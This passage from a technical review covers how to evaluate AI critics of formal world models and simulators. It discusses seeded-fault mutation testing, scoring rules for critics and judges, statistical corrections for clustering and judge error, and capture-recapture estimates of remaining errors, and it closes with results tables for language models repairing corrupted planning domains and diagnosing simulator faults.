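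Running the verifier on both versions of the model is a more direct test of whether an edit matters. Let m be the reference model, m′ the mutant and π a design. The verifier computes the values ψ(π, m) and ψ(π, m′) and compares each with the permitted range. If only one value falls inside the range, the edit has changed the verdict on that design.

The result depends on which designs the evaluator tries. Suppose valve B is cheaper than valve A but fails on 2% of demands instead of 1%. The table gives each valve's computed chance of an overflow in 100 days, which must not exceed 10%.

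| Demand probability in the model | Valve A | Valve B | Highest failure probability accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (reference) | 9.5%, accept | 18.1%, reject | 1.05% |
| 0.05 | 4.9%, accept | 9.5%, accept | 2.11% |
| 0.104 | 9.9%, accept | 18.8%, reject | 1.01% |
| 0.2 | 18.1%, reject | 33.0%, reject | 0.53% |

Halving the demand probability to 0.05 does not change the verdict on valve A, so an evaluator who tests only valve A will conclude that the edit is harmless. But the altered model gives valve B a daily overflow probability of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, the same as the reference gives valve A. Valve B passes with a computed risk of 9.5%, although its true risk is 18.1%.

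The last column of the table does not depend on particular valves. If d is the demand probability and q is the valve's failure probability, the design meets the limit if d × q is at most about 0.00105. The reference therefore accepts valves up to q = 0.0105, and the mutant accepts them up to q = 0.0211. The mutant wrongly accepts every valve with q between those values. If someone used the altered model to find the cheapest acceptable valve, and cheaper valves fail more often, the search would choose a valve at or near the top of that interval.

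Doubling the demand probability to 0.2 has the opposite effect. Valve A fails the specification even though it is good enough, so the operator pays for a better valve than the tank needs. Both errors change a verdict, but only the halved probability can lead to an overflow that the proof was supposed to rule out. An evaluator should record the direction of each fault and report recall separately for the dangerous ones.

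Few models are simple enough to solve for the whole interval. For the rest, the evaluator has to choose a set of designs, which should include some near the limit and some that the reference rejects. The rejected designs are necessary because a model that is too optimistic can be detected only when it accepts a design that the reference rejects. They are easy to forget because a project usually has one design, and it usually passes.

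Checking whether a model still produces good results can be just as misleading. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, trained a program to swing up Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, and gave it extra reward based on the pendulum's energy. They derived the energy formula from simulators in which a mass was wrong. The learning score was −147.8 without the extra reward and −91.3 with it when the mass was correct. A mass error of 100% left the score about the same, at −90.8, and an error of 300% lowered it only to −100.5. An evaluator who judged faults by their effect on training would have dismissed a doubled mass as harmless, but the error would matter to someone who used the simulator to prepare a controller for real hardware.

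### Killing mutants with the verifier

Once the evaluator knows that a mutant is faulty, they still have to find out whether the project's existing checks would have exposed it. One way is to change the model and leave the specification alone. Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking*, using two models written for the model checker SPIN. Minepump, a standard academic example, describes a controller that pumps water out of a mine and has to respond to methane. It has 12 properties that should always hold. ADAPRO describes a software framework used by an experiment at CERN and has 17 properties.

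The tool changed each relevant symbol once, for example by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. SPIN then checked every mutant against the original properties. Minepump's specification killed 61.5% of 88 mutants and ADAPRO's killed 39.8% of 406. ADAPRO's result is more surprising because its developers had used the same properties to find important problems that hundreds of hours of testing had missed. The true figures are somewhat higher, since the team removed only the most obvious equivalent mutants, such as changes to print statements. Two of Minepump's properties, both about the pump not running forever while methane is present, killed nothing. Cordy and colleagues suggest that they are either trivial or so intricate that only a very different model would violate them.

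The properties that Cordy and colleagues check are statements about every possible run of the model. If a mutant only removes runs, every such statement that was true of the original is also true of the mutant, so no specification that the original satisfies can kill it. They treat these mutants as a nuisance to filter out, much like equivalent mutants. But such mutants matter more for world models than for the two examples, which mainly describe software and not its surroundings.

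Omitting a hazard from a world model removes runs. Deleting the possibility that a valve sticks, or that the moon rises over a radar station, makes the model's world safer than the real one, so every design that passed before still passes. A verifier of this kind can't catch the mistake at Thule, however strong its specification. The verdict test can catch it if the evaluator includes a design that the complete model rejects.

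Goldweber and colleagues changed the specification instead of the program. Their tool, IronSpec, works with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It starts with a program that provably meets its specification, then makes one change at a time to the specification. For a requirement on the program's results, it discards changes that leave the requirement equivalent or weaker, since the proof would pass anyway, and changes that make it vacuous, so that any program would satisfy it. It then reruns the whole proof. If the program also meets a stronger specification, the original allows behavior that the program never shows, and a person has to decide whether the specification should allow that behavior. In one such case, a program that always returned an error would have met the specification of a verified file server.

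The team found ten specification bugs in six real systems, only some of them through mutation. A simple check for outputs that the specification leaves unconstrained led to five of the bugs, and small hand-written proofs about particular cases led to the three in QBFT. Mutation led to bugs in the other two systems. Of the 61 mutants that survived, 36 came from small examples known to be faulty and 25 came from real systems. The team classed 13 mutants as false positives, all from the real systems, where they made up just over half of the survivors. Of the other 12 from real systems, three pointed to parts of a model that nothing used, and nine pointed to real weaknesses.

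Some of the false positives were useful. The QBFT proof still passed when mutations restricted the attacker further or removed it entirely. These mutants revealed no bug by themselves, because restricting an attacker can't break a safety proof. But they led the team to ask whether the original description already restricted the attacker too much, and it did.

In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) also worked with Dafny but changed the programs and kept the specifications. They applied 40 operators to 794 programs and obtained 118,458 mutants. Thirty of the operators came from tools for other languages and ten from their own study of bug fixes in Dafny projects. On average, a program's specification killed 82% of its mutants. Excluding invalid and timed-out mutants, the specifications killed 73% of the mutants from the borrowed operators and 67% of those from the bug-fix operators.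 This modest gap suggests that standard operators make specifications look slightly stronger than they are.

More than 30,000 mutants survived. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 of them, from 24 randomly chosen files, which took one person eight hours. They found that 157 were equivalent to the original program and 77 pointed to five weak specifications, while the other 50 remained unclear. One weak specification, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new value, so a program that did nothing would have passed. Three others had the flaw that Lahiri describes, in which an empty list counts as a correct answer.

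Only 27% of the examined survivors revealed a weakness, although all of them had passed the verifier. IronSpec can filter more of its mutants automatically because a specification is a logical statement, and a program can often determine whether one statement implies another. Comparing two pieces of code this way is much harder. Evaluators who mutate simulators will therefore probably spend most of their time on survivors that turn out to be harmless.

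### Checking simulators with known equations

A simulator often has no formal specification to check mutants against, but it may have to obey known equations. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested how well such equations expose faults in versions of Acrobot and Reacher, a simulated robot arm. For example, if a simulator reports the sine and cosine of an angle, their squares must sum to one. The arm's fingertip position must match its joint angles, and the energy of a pendulum without friction or a motor must stay constant. The method runs a trusted simulator and a suspect one, measures how much each violates each equation, and reports the equations that the suspect violates significantly more than the trusted one.

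The test used 15 faults, chosen in advance along with the equations that each should break. Seven were wrong parameters, such as a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0. Two dropped a term from the equations of motion, two concerned the numerical step, and four scrambled what the simulator reports. Without measurement noise, the method detected all 15 faults and identified the right equations for each, with no false alarms on two unaltered simulators. It also identified the responsible parameter for all seven parameter faults. With a small amount of noise, it detected and localized 12 of the 15.

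In the same noiseless setting, general statistical comparisons of the two simulators' output detected 10 to 12 of the 15 faults and raised a false alarm on one unaltered simulator, only because its random starting conditions differed. But a standard test applied to the deviations from each equation localized 14. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a good list of equations, and the paper's more elaborate algebra added little. Someone has to supply that list and a simulator known to obey it. If either is missing, we can infer little from this result about how easy the faults would be to find.

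The same method exposed flaws in simulators that researchers already use. In the released version of Reacher, the reported fingertip position comes from a slightly earlier moment than the reported joint angles. The discrepancy is a few billionths and doesn't affect anyone's results. Acrobot has a more serious limitation for this purpose, because its time step is so coarse that numerical error disturbs the energy more than a 30% parameter error would. Checking the energy equation at that step size could not localize any of the parameter errors tried, but with a step a quarter as long it localized errors of 0.1%. An evaluator who used either release as a reference would copy its flaw into every mutant.

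### Which mutants belong in a critic's test

Equivalent mutants don't count as faults, but a few are worth keeping as controls, because a critic that reports an error at the edited spot in one has raised a false alarm. Unclear cases, such as the 50 in the MutDafny sample, need separate treatment because they can greatly change the measured recall. If a critic reported 60 of the 77 clear cases and none of the unclear ones, its recall would be 78% with the unclear cases excluded and 47% if they were all faults. The result to report is that range, unless someone resolves enough of the unclear cases to narrow it.

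A critic adds to the verifier only by catching genuine faults that the verifier misses. If a test contains 100 faults and the verifier catches 60, only the remaining 40 can show what a critic adds. A world model with a valid safety proof has already passed its verifier, so any remaining errors are ones the verifier missed for that design. Scoring critics on caught and missed faults together can even reverse the ranking of two critics.

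| | Killed faults reported (of 60) | Surviving faults reported (of 40) | Overall recall | Faults missed by both critic and verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 54 | 12 | 66% | 28 |
| Critic 2 | 30 | 28 | 58% | 12 |

Critic 1 has the higher recall, but a project that already runs the verifier should choose critic 2, because critic 2 and the verifier together miss fewer than half as many faults as critic 1 and the verifier.

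Whether a fault survives depends on the checks as much as on the fault. DUCO's tests killed 41% of one model's mutants and 96% of another's. A fault in the tank model may survive with valve A but not with a different valve. The evaluator should therefore save the verifier's result for each combination of mutant, design and specification, and repeat the sorting when any of them changes. If a project has known equations for its simulator, the faults they expose also count as killed, but without those equations the faults survive and only a critic is likely to find them.

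Killed mutants are still useful for testing whether a critic can explain a rejection. When the verifier rejects valve A because the model is missing the condition that an overflow requires a demand, the engineers see only a computed risk of 63% and may spend weeks looking for a better valve. A critic that points out the missing condition saves them that work, and could do so before anyone has a design to verify. But the verifier already rejects valve A when the model has this fault, so finding the fault gives little evidence about how many errors remain in a model that has passed.

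## How a critic's reports are scored and recall is estimated

Scoring a critic requires deciding which of its comments match which seeded faults, how to treat comments that match none, and how much of the result could be due to chance. The rules for these decisions can change the estimated recall more than switching to a different critic would.

### What counts as a hit

An evaluator can credit a critic for saying the model is faulty, for locating the fault, or only for explaining what is actually wrong. Suppose the seeded fault lowers the tank's demand probability from 0.1 to 0.05. Five possible reports would score as follows.

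| Report | Calls the model faulty | Names the right place | Explains the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computed overflow risk looks too low | yes | no | no |
| The demand probability looks wrong | yes | yes | no |
| The demand probability is too high | yes | yes | no |
| The demand probability is half the rate in the valve's log | yes | yes | yes |
| The valve corrodes, so the days are not independent | yes | no | no |

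The report about corrosion may well be true, but it is unrelated to the seeded fault. Reports of this kind made a large difference in *From Prose to Properties*, which used results tables from two machine-learning papers, each with a claim about which method does better. The study altered numbers in the tables so that a comparison the claim relied on now contradicted it. The critics were two set-ups of one language model, one with a calculator. To score a hit, a critic had to reject the claim and cite a comparison that the alteration affected, with the correct numbers.

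The critic without the calculator did this for 342 of the 553 faults. In 127 of its 211 misses, it correctly rejected the claim, but because of a different comparison. The loosest rule would count such cases as hits, which would raise this critic's recall from 62% to at least 85% and the other critic's from 58% to at least 71%.

Part of the reason is that one of the two tables contradicted its claim before anyone altered it. Copies of that table contained 265 of the faults, so a critic that noticed only the original contradiction could have scored 265 hits under the loosest rule without finding any seeded faults. A reference world model probably contains some natural errors too, and a critic can nearly always find something true to object to. The loosest rule is therefore a poor basis for estimating recall.

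Giving credit for the right location is easy to automate but can be too generous. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and automatically matched reviewers' findings to them. A finding earned three points for the exact line number, up to four for keywords shared with the description of the error, and one for the right type of error. A match needed only two points, so the right line number was enough, whatever the reviewer wrote about it. Under this rule, a critic that picked lines at random would often get credit in a model as short as the tank's.

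Keyword matching can miss reports written in another language, and it can produce false matches. Song's materials were in Korean, but in one run 20 of one critic's 30 reviews came back in English, so they could share few words with the Korean descriptions. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result*, planted defects in eight code files and searched the reviewers' comments for keywords specific to each defect. To check for false matches, Kwon also tried each file's keywords on the other seven files, where they should match nothing, and got 4 matches in 56 attempts.

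The strictest rule, which requires the critic to explain the fault, is the right one for estimating recall, because only an explanation shows that the critic found the seeded fault and not something near it. A critic can explain the fault without reproducing the recorded edit, as the satellite example showed.

The evaluator also needs a rule for scoring runs that return nothing. The critic with the calculator failed to complete 53 of its 504 checks, mostly because it hit a limit on input length, and *From Prose to Properties* counts these as misses. On the checks that both critics completed, the one with the calculator found slightly more faults, 318 of 484 against 307. Counting failures as misses shows how well the whole system would serve a user, whereas the result without them measures the language model. When the two rules rank critics differently, as they do here, the evaluator should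 report both results.

### Clean controls and unmatched reports

A test needs clean controls, which are copies without a seeded fault, because faulty models alone cannot distinguish a discerning critic from one that objects to everything. In *From Prose to Properties*, 485 of the 504 distinct inputs contradicted the claim, so a critic that always rejected it would have been right on 96% of them. The two real critics were right on 91% and 76%. Neither raised a false alarm on any of the 19 controls, but that is a small sample. A critic that wrongly rejects 15% of clean inputs would still make no mistakes on 19 of them about one time in 20.

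Clean controls may still contain natural errors, since the evaluator knows only that nobody seeded a fault in them. Maniar and Banatt took this into account when they built BugGym for the game company Riot Games (*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, 2026). BugGym contains 48 quests from an unpublished role-playing game, each in a clean version and a version with a planted bug. AI agents played the quests and reported problems. A separate language model, which could read the game's code and the list of planted bugs, then classified each report as a planted bug, a genuine but unplanted bug, a false alarm or inconclusive.

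The agent running on GPT-6 Astra found 31 of the 48 planted bugs and 11 distinct unplanned ones. The judge confirmed 66 of its 67 reports and left one undecided. If every report that matched no planted bug had counted as a false alarm, the agent's precision would have been about 46% instead of 98.5%.

Maniar and Banatt excluded unplanned bugs from recall because nobody knows how many the game contains. They did not calculate a false-positive rate, the share of sound items that a critic wrongly flags, because they had no set of items known to be sound. Instead, they gave the false-discovery rate, the share of reports that are wrong, which requires only a verdict on each report.

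Such verdicts are harder to reach for a world model. The judge in BugGym could settle most disputes by reading the game's code, but a report that the tank's valve corrodes is a claim about a real valve. The report counts as undecided until someone inspects the valve or finds its maintenance records. Many reports may be left undecided. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) seeded nine defects in each of 47 software design documents. One AI reviewer produced an average of 23 findings per document, about 18 of which matched no seeded defect. Farrag did not judge whether those findings were correct and used their number as a measure of how much a developer would have to read.

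Any natural error in the reference model is also in every mutant. If a critic finds one, the evaluator should count it once, no matter how many mutants the critic reports it in, and correct the reference before making new mutants.

### Checking the judge

Deciding whether a report explains a fault takes judgment, and in large tests the judge is usually another language model. It can miss a report that describes the fault or credit one that doesn't. Farrag measured both kinds of mistake in a panel of three language models from different developers.

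To measure how often the judges recognize a correct finding, a fourth language model wrote findings that correctly described seeded defects, and Farrag planted them in the material the judges assessed. The judges recognized 3,362 of 3,384, or 99.3%. To measure how often the judges give credit wrongly, Farrag gave them six sham defects per document along with the real ones. These described errors that nobody had seeded, so a reviewer should not have reported them. The judges still credited reviewers with finding 26 of 2,256, or 1.2%.

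With these two rates an evaluator can correct the recall figure. Let r be the critic's true recall, p the recall according to the judges, s the share of planted findings they recognize, and f the share of shams they credit. The judges credit a fault with probability s if the critic reported it and with probability f if it did not. Therefore

p = r × s + (1 − r) × f,

and solving for r gives

r = (p − f) / (s − f).

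Farrag took this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests. At the panel's overall rates, it hardly changes the result, and an observed recall of 62.4% stays at 62.4%. The correction is larger for a weaker judge. If s is 0.85 and f is 0.10, an observed recall of 60% becomes 67%, and an observed recall of 20% becomes 13%. Without the correction, this judge would make the estimated recall too low for a good critic and too high for a bad one.

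The sham rate also depends on what the judge is reading, so Farrag estimated it separately for each kind of review and defect. Long reports give a judge more chances to make a false match. One system tested, a five-stage review tool from Google, merges the comments from its stages into a final report. Adding the stage reports to the final one raised the tool's observed recall from 44.9% to 52.0%, but the number of shams credited also rose, from 11 of 282 to 24 of 282. If the judges recognized 99% of genuine matches in both cases, the corrected recall figures are 43% and 48%, and about two of the seven points gained would be due to false matches.

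The correction assumes that the judges make mistakes on real reports as often as on the controls. This is doubtful, because a finding written to describe a known defect is probably clearer than a critic's partly correct remark. A match with a sham isn't always a mistake either, since the reviewer may have actually reported that nonexistent defect. Farrag's results give some reason for concern because they changed with the judges' instructions. Under the first version, the five-stage tool's corrected recall was 3.9 points below that of a single reviewer, with a confidence interval that included zero. Under a revised version, it was 7.8 points below, and the interval excluded zero. Two other language models reviewed 114 cases where the versions disagreed, and they disagreed with each other on 81. Larger differences appeared under both versions, so judge error is mainly a problem when critics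 have similar recall. Having people label a sample of the critic's own reports would test the correction's assumption directly.

The controls must also be hard enough. Kwon used a language model to decide whether reviewers' comments on code were true. In a test, the model rejected all 206 fabricated comments, many of which referred to things that did not exist in the file. Kwon concluded that this proved little, because the model could have rejected them without reading the code closely. Kwon therefore took true comments and changed one detail in each, such as a location or a constant. The model rejected all 12 altered comments and accepted 11 of 12 unaltered ones, abstaining on the other. This is stronger evidence, but with only 12 altered comments, the model could still be missing up to about a quarter of such falsehoods. Kwon had to discard a first version of this test because the labels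 and the order of the comments revealed which ones were false.

### How far chance could move the figure

A critic that finds 80 of 100 seeded faults has an observed recall of 80%. If the faults are independent, the standard Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%.

Faults in the same model are usually not independent. A critic that understands how valves work will do well on most of the tank's faults, and a critic that misreads the model's notation will do badly on most of them. The intra-model correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if faults in the same model are no more alike than faults in different models, and 1 if the critic always finds either all of a model's faults or none. With m faults per model, the design effect is

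1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

and dividing the number of faults by it gives the number of independent faults that would be equally informative. If the 100 faults sit ten to a model and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 100 faults are worth about 27 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 62% and 91%. Spreading the same 100 faults over 50 models, two in each, would reduce the design effect to 1.3 and make them worth about 77.

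Many projects have only one reference model, so all 100 faults belong to a single cluster and the data contain no information about how the critic's recall varies between models. A confidence interval can then describe only how the critic would do on more faults of the same kinds in the same model.

Running the critic again on the same faults adds little. Farrag removed 141 agreed decisions from documents and had a single reviewer read each document three times. The reviewer noticed 79 of the removals in all three readings, 43 in none, and only 19 in one or two. If the readings had been independent, each with the reviewer's average success rate of 62%, it would have missed only seven or eight removals all three times.

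Kwon shows the problem with treating repeated runs as independent. Four AI reviewers each checked eight files three times. One found the planted defects in 22 of its 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. In 21 of the 32 combinations of reviewer and file, the reviewer either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. Fisher's exact test nevertheless treats each reviewer's 24 runs as separate evidence. It gives a p-value of 0.017 for the difference between the two reviewers, which would normally count as significant because reviewers of equal ability would differ this much less than 2% of the time.

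Kwon therefore repeated the analysis with the file as the unit. If two reviewers are equally good, swapping their results on any one file gives an equally likely outcome, so eight files produce 2^8 = 256 equally likely patterns. The better reviewer was ahead on five files and tied on the other three. A result at least this lopsided, in either direction, has probability 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. For a second comparison, 18 of 24 against 9 of 24, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.109.

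The reviewer that scored higher may be better, but eight files are too few to show it. Kwon calculates that a follow-up would need 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the difference, and that more runs on the same eight would not help. Chance differences between runs were also large. Two set-ups used identical prompts in their first round, but after that round one had found the defects in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20 of 24.

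An evaluator can avoid assuming a value for ρ by resampling. Farrag drew new sets of 47 documents at random from the original 47, allowing repeats, and recalculated every figure for each set, including the judges' error rates. The spread of results over 2,000 draws gives an interval that accounts for both clustering and uncertainty about the judges.

### From seeded recall to the errors that remain

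The figures so far describe seeded faults. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) credit Mills with a way to estimate the number of natural errors from them. In 1972, Mills proposed that one member of a testing team plant errors in a program and another look for them. The second person will usually find some natural errors too, and the counts of planted and natural errors found are used together to make the estimate.

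Let K be the number of seeded faults, k the number of those found, N the unknown number of natural errors, and n the number of those found. If the critic finds both kinds at the same rate, then k/K = n/N, and therefore

N = n × K / k.

If a critic finds 80 of 100 seeded faults and 12 natural errors, the estimated total number of natural errors is N = 12 × 100 / 80 = 15, so three remain undiscovered. If the critic really finds only half of the natural errors, there were 24 and 12 remain. The counts are the same in both cases, so we couldn't tell from them that the estimate of undiscovered errors is too low by a factor of four.

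Chance matters here too, because 12 is a small number. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's estimate. Even if we knew that the critic's recall on natural errors was exactly 80%, finding 12 would be compatible with anywhere from zero to about eight remaining errors. The recall is also uncertain. If it falls from 91% to 62%, the two ends of the clustered interval, the best estimate of the remaining errors rises from about one to about seven.

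Mills's method requires the critic to have the same opportunity to find seeded faults and natural errors. The critic has this if all the faults go into one copy of the program. But if the evaluator makes 100 mutants with one fault each, the critic sees each seeded fault once and each natural error 100 times, so the count of natural errors would be too high. The evaluator can avoid this by counting only the natural errors that the critic reports in a single reading of the reference model. Separate mutants do keep the faults out of the working copy, which makes them less likely to be left in the software. Simon Fraser University's course page *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* repeats a warning about this risk.

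The most important assumption is equal detectability: on average, the critic is as likely to find a natural error as a seeded one, though individual errors can differ in difficulty. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an early test of this assumption. The researchers took 17 Pascal programs, written independently for the same task, and produced 408 versions with one seeded error each. They measured difficulty by how long a program ran on average before it failed. Both seeded and natural errors varied greatly in difficulty.

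That is mildly encouraging, since it shows that seeded errors need not all be easy. But two groups of errors can both include easy and hard ones and still differ greatly in average difficulty. Aurigemma and Panko report that in practice, seeding has given good estimates of how many easy errors remain but poor estimates for hard ones. This is unfortunate for safety proofs, because the errors left after a thorough review are mostly hard. Reweighting the seeded results by error type can correct for some known differences in the mix of errors, as a later section explains.

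### Two critics instead of seeded faults

Capture-recapture estimates the number of errors without seeding any. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) describes it for inspectors who overlook some defects. One inspector's count is consistent with any recall, so the method adds a second inspector and uses the number of errors that both find.

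Suppose a model has N errors, and two critics independently find each one with probabilities p₁ and p₂. On average, the first critic finds N × p₁ errors, the second finds N × p₂, and both find N × p₁ × p₂. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives N. If the critics find 20 and 15 errors, with 12 in common, the estimate is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Their estimated recalls are 80% and 60%. Together they have found 23 different errors, so an estimated two remain.

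The estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the two critics find errors independently. Suppose the model has 15 more errors that neither critic can find, perhaps because both read only the model's text and these errors came from misreading a document that neither has seen. The critics' reports would be the same and the estimate would still be 25, but the true total would be 40 and the recalls would be 50% and 37.5%. The estimate is also too low when the errors that one critic misses are only harder than average for the other to find. The overlap is then larger than independence predicts, and the total is estimated by dividing by the overlap.

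Seeded faults let us measure this bias because the true total is known. Song and Farrag did not use capture-recapture, but both published the counts required for it. Song compared two critics based on models from different developers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For Farrag's data, one critic is the combined output of three readings by the single reviewer, and the other is Google's five-stage tool running on the same model.

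| Data | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Both | Estimated total | True total | Estimated missed by both | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | 56 | 64 | 35 | 102 | 150 | 17 | 65 |
| Farrag, all defects | 230 | 190 | 179 | 244 | 423 | 3 | 182 |
| Farrag, without hidden requirements | 229 | 188 | 179 | 241 | 282 | 3 | 44 |

Farrag's full set includes 141 defects that contradict requirements stated only in a conversation that neither critic had seen. Nobody could expect the critics to find these, but a world model can have the same kind of error when it departs from what its users wanted. The last row leaves these defects out, and the critics still missed 44 others, where the formula predicts about three. A team relying on the formula would have believed that its two critics had found 99% of the defects, when they had found 84%.

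Using critics from different developers helps somewhat. In Song's data, two reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of the errors that either of them found, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models. But the two critics in the table still shared 35 errors, when independent critics would have shared only about 24.

More elaborate versions of the method allow for errors that differ in difficulty. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) lists four basic models, according to whether errors, inspectors, both or neither differ. The models for errors of unequal difficulty give particular weight to errors found only once, since a large number of these suggests that many others were missed. Wang and colleagues applied several such estimators to 218 software tests by online workers. In the second half of each test, the median error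 in the predicted number of bugs was below 3%. However, they treated the bugs that workers eventually reported as the total, so this shows that the method can predict how many bugs people will report, but is little evidence of how well it accounts for bugs that nobody reports.

Farrag's repeated readings provide a harder test. The single reviewer noticed 98 of the 141 removed decisions in at least one of its three readings. Judging by its counts, it noticed 79 three times, 8 twice and 11 once. From these figures, the most general of the four models, which allows both errors and inspectors to differ, estimates a total of about 103 decisions. That would leave about five unnoticed, but the true number was 43. The reviewer was consistent about what it noticed and missed, so few decisions turned up only once. An error that a critic never notices does not appear in the counts, so a formula that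 uses only those counts cannot include it.

An evaluator could combine the two methods by using seeded faults to measure how often two critics miss the same errors. In Song's data, the true total is 1.46 times the capture-recapture estimate. Applying that factor to the example with 20, 15 and 12 errors would raise the estimate from 25 to about 37, and the number missed by both critics from 2 to about 14. This is probably closer to the truth than assuming independence, but it works only if the critics' misses overlap as much for natural errors as for seeded ones.

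## What critics have scored on formal models and simulators

AI critics can now find most of the faults that researchers seed in planning domains, and the best critics find nearly all the faults seeded in one simulator. Critics are less reliable at judging whether a fault matters. There is less evidence on naturally occurring errors, and most of it is less encouraging.

### Repairing corrupted planning domains

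The most direct figures for a formal world model come from *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, published in August 2026. An earlier team had corrupted 12 planning domains from international competitions by adding or removing preconditions and effects at random. The new study tested whether 15 language models could name the edits that would repair each domain. A proposal counted toward recall only if it specified the right action, condition and change. Precision is the share of a model's proposals that were correct. A different edit with the same effect got no credit, even if the model had identified the fault.

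Each model worked in two settings. In the first, it saw only the corrupted domain and had to infer what the original modelers intended from the names of actions and conditions. In the second, it also received test plans, some of which should reach their goal and others fail at a stated step. The comparison program, which uses no language model, searches for the smallest set of edits that makes every test plan succeed or fail as it should.

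| Critic | Precision, domain only | Recall, domain only | Precision, with test plans | Recall, with test plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2, high effort | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high effort | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, default effort | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Phi-4 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Symbolic program | n/a | n/a | 0.69 | 0.41 |

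DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest recall, but at the setting that produced it, about four in ten of the model's proposed repairs were wrong. GLM 5.2 found slightly fewer faults and raised far fewer false alarms. Phi-4, a small model from 2024, found almost no faults. At default effort, the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from 0.53 among models released in 2025 to 0.85 among those released in 2026. The only closed model tested was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the strongest closed models of 2026 may well do better.

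The test plans let DeepSeek V4 Pro discard many false repairs at high effort, but they lowered GLM 5.2's recall. The researchers suggest the plans didn't help more because reasoning about many long plans at once is difficult and can exceed a model's context window. Some runs ended in context-limit errors or unreadable answers.

The symbolic program satisfies every test plan by design, yet it recovered only 41% of the true repairs. Several small sets of edits may pass the same tests, and nothing in the program favors the one that makes sense. Language models can use an action's name to choose among them, since an action called "unlock" should probably require a key.

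Language models can propose repairs that fail the tests. GLM 5.2's high-effort repairs, made without seeing the plans, passed an average of 82% of the tests, but only 6% in the Thoughtful domain. A single missed fault could cause such a low score if it affects an action that nearly every plan uses. The researchers recommend having a language model rank the plausible repairs and a symbolic program enforce the tests.

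These recall figures are probably higher than a critic would achieve in practice. Every prompt described the domain as flawed, and the test included no uncorrupted domains. We therefore can't tell whether a model would have flagged a domain without that hint, or how many repairs it would propose for a sound one. The competition domains are also public, so a model may have memorized the original and compared the corrupted version against it. A critic couldn't do this with a newly written formal model, such as one of a water tank.

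The names may also have helped. The researchers left out one domain, Mprime, because its names are deliberately misleading. Random corruption doesn't change names, so an action's name still indicates what the action should do. An engineer who misunderstands a valve may choose names that fit the misunderstanding, which would make the error look correct.

The study ran each model once on each domain, repeating only the calls that failed, so it doesn't measure how much a model's answers vary between runs. It also covered only twelve domains, so its averages are imprecise. DeepSeek V4 Pro's F1 score with test plans at high effort averaged 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across domains, which gives a margin of error of about 0.11.

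### Noticing a simulator's fault and judging its consequences

A critic can notice a fault without knowing whether it affects the decision at hand. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured these two abilities separately, using a simulator that predicts how quickly a GPU cluster will answer requests to a language model under different scheduling designs. The simulator is a formal world model of the cluster, and the designs are the candidates under review.

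The team made seven faulty versions of the simulator, each with one altered computation. One version gives every pair of GPUs its own network link, although in the specification they share an interface. Another combines the costs of several requests by taking the largest instead of the sum. A third interpolates with y₀ + r × y₁ instead of y₀ + r × (y₁ − y₀).

For each fault, the team looked for pairs of workloads on which the faulty simulator recommends the same design, but the correct simulator recommends that design for only one of them. With the network fault, for example, ignoring the shared interface may leave the ranking unchanged if the GPUs exchange little data, but long documents produce large transfers that can reverse it. The verdict test involves the same distinction, but here the critics had to make it themselves, using the faulty simulator's code and outputs and a description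 of the real system.

A critic that always follows the recommendation gets exactly one problem in each pair right. Hwang and colleagues ran 13 models three times on each of 29 pairs, for 87 attempts per model. After the model chose a design, they asked it to review the choice and name any simulator limitation it considered consequential. Another language model then checked whether the answer identified the seeded fault. The table shows seven of the 13 models.

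| Model | Identified the fault (of 174) | Right when the recommendation was sound (of 87) | Right when the fault had overturned it (of 87) | Both right (of 87) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 174 | 80 | 86 | 79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 171 | 69 | 81 | 65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 167 | 67 | 49 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 82 | 32 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 112 | 76 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82 | 86 | 16 | 16 |
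| Grok 4.5 | 13 | 87 | 2 | 2 |

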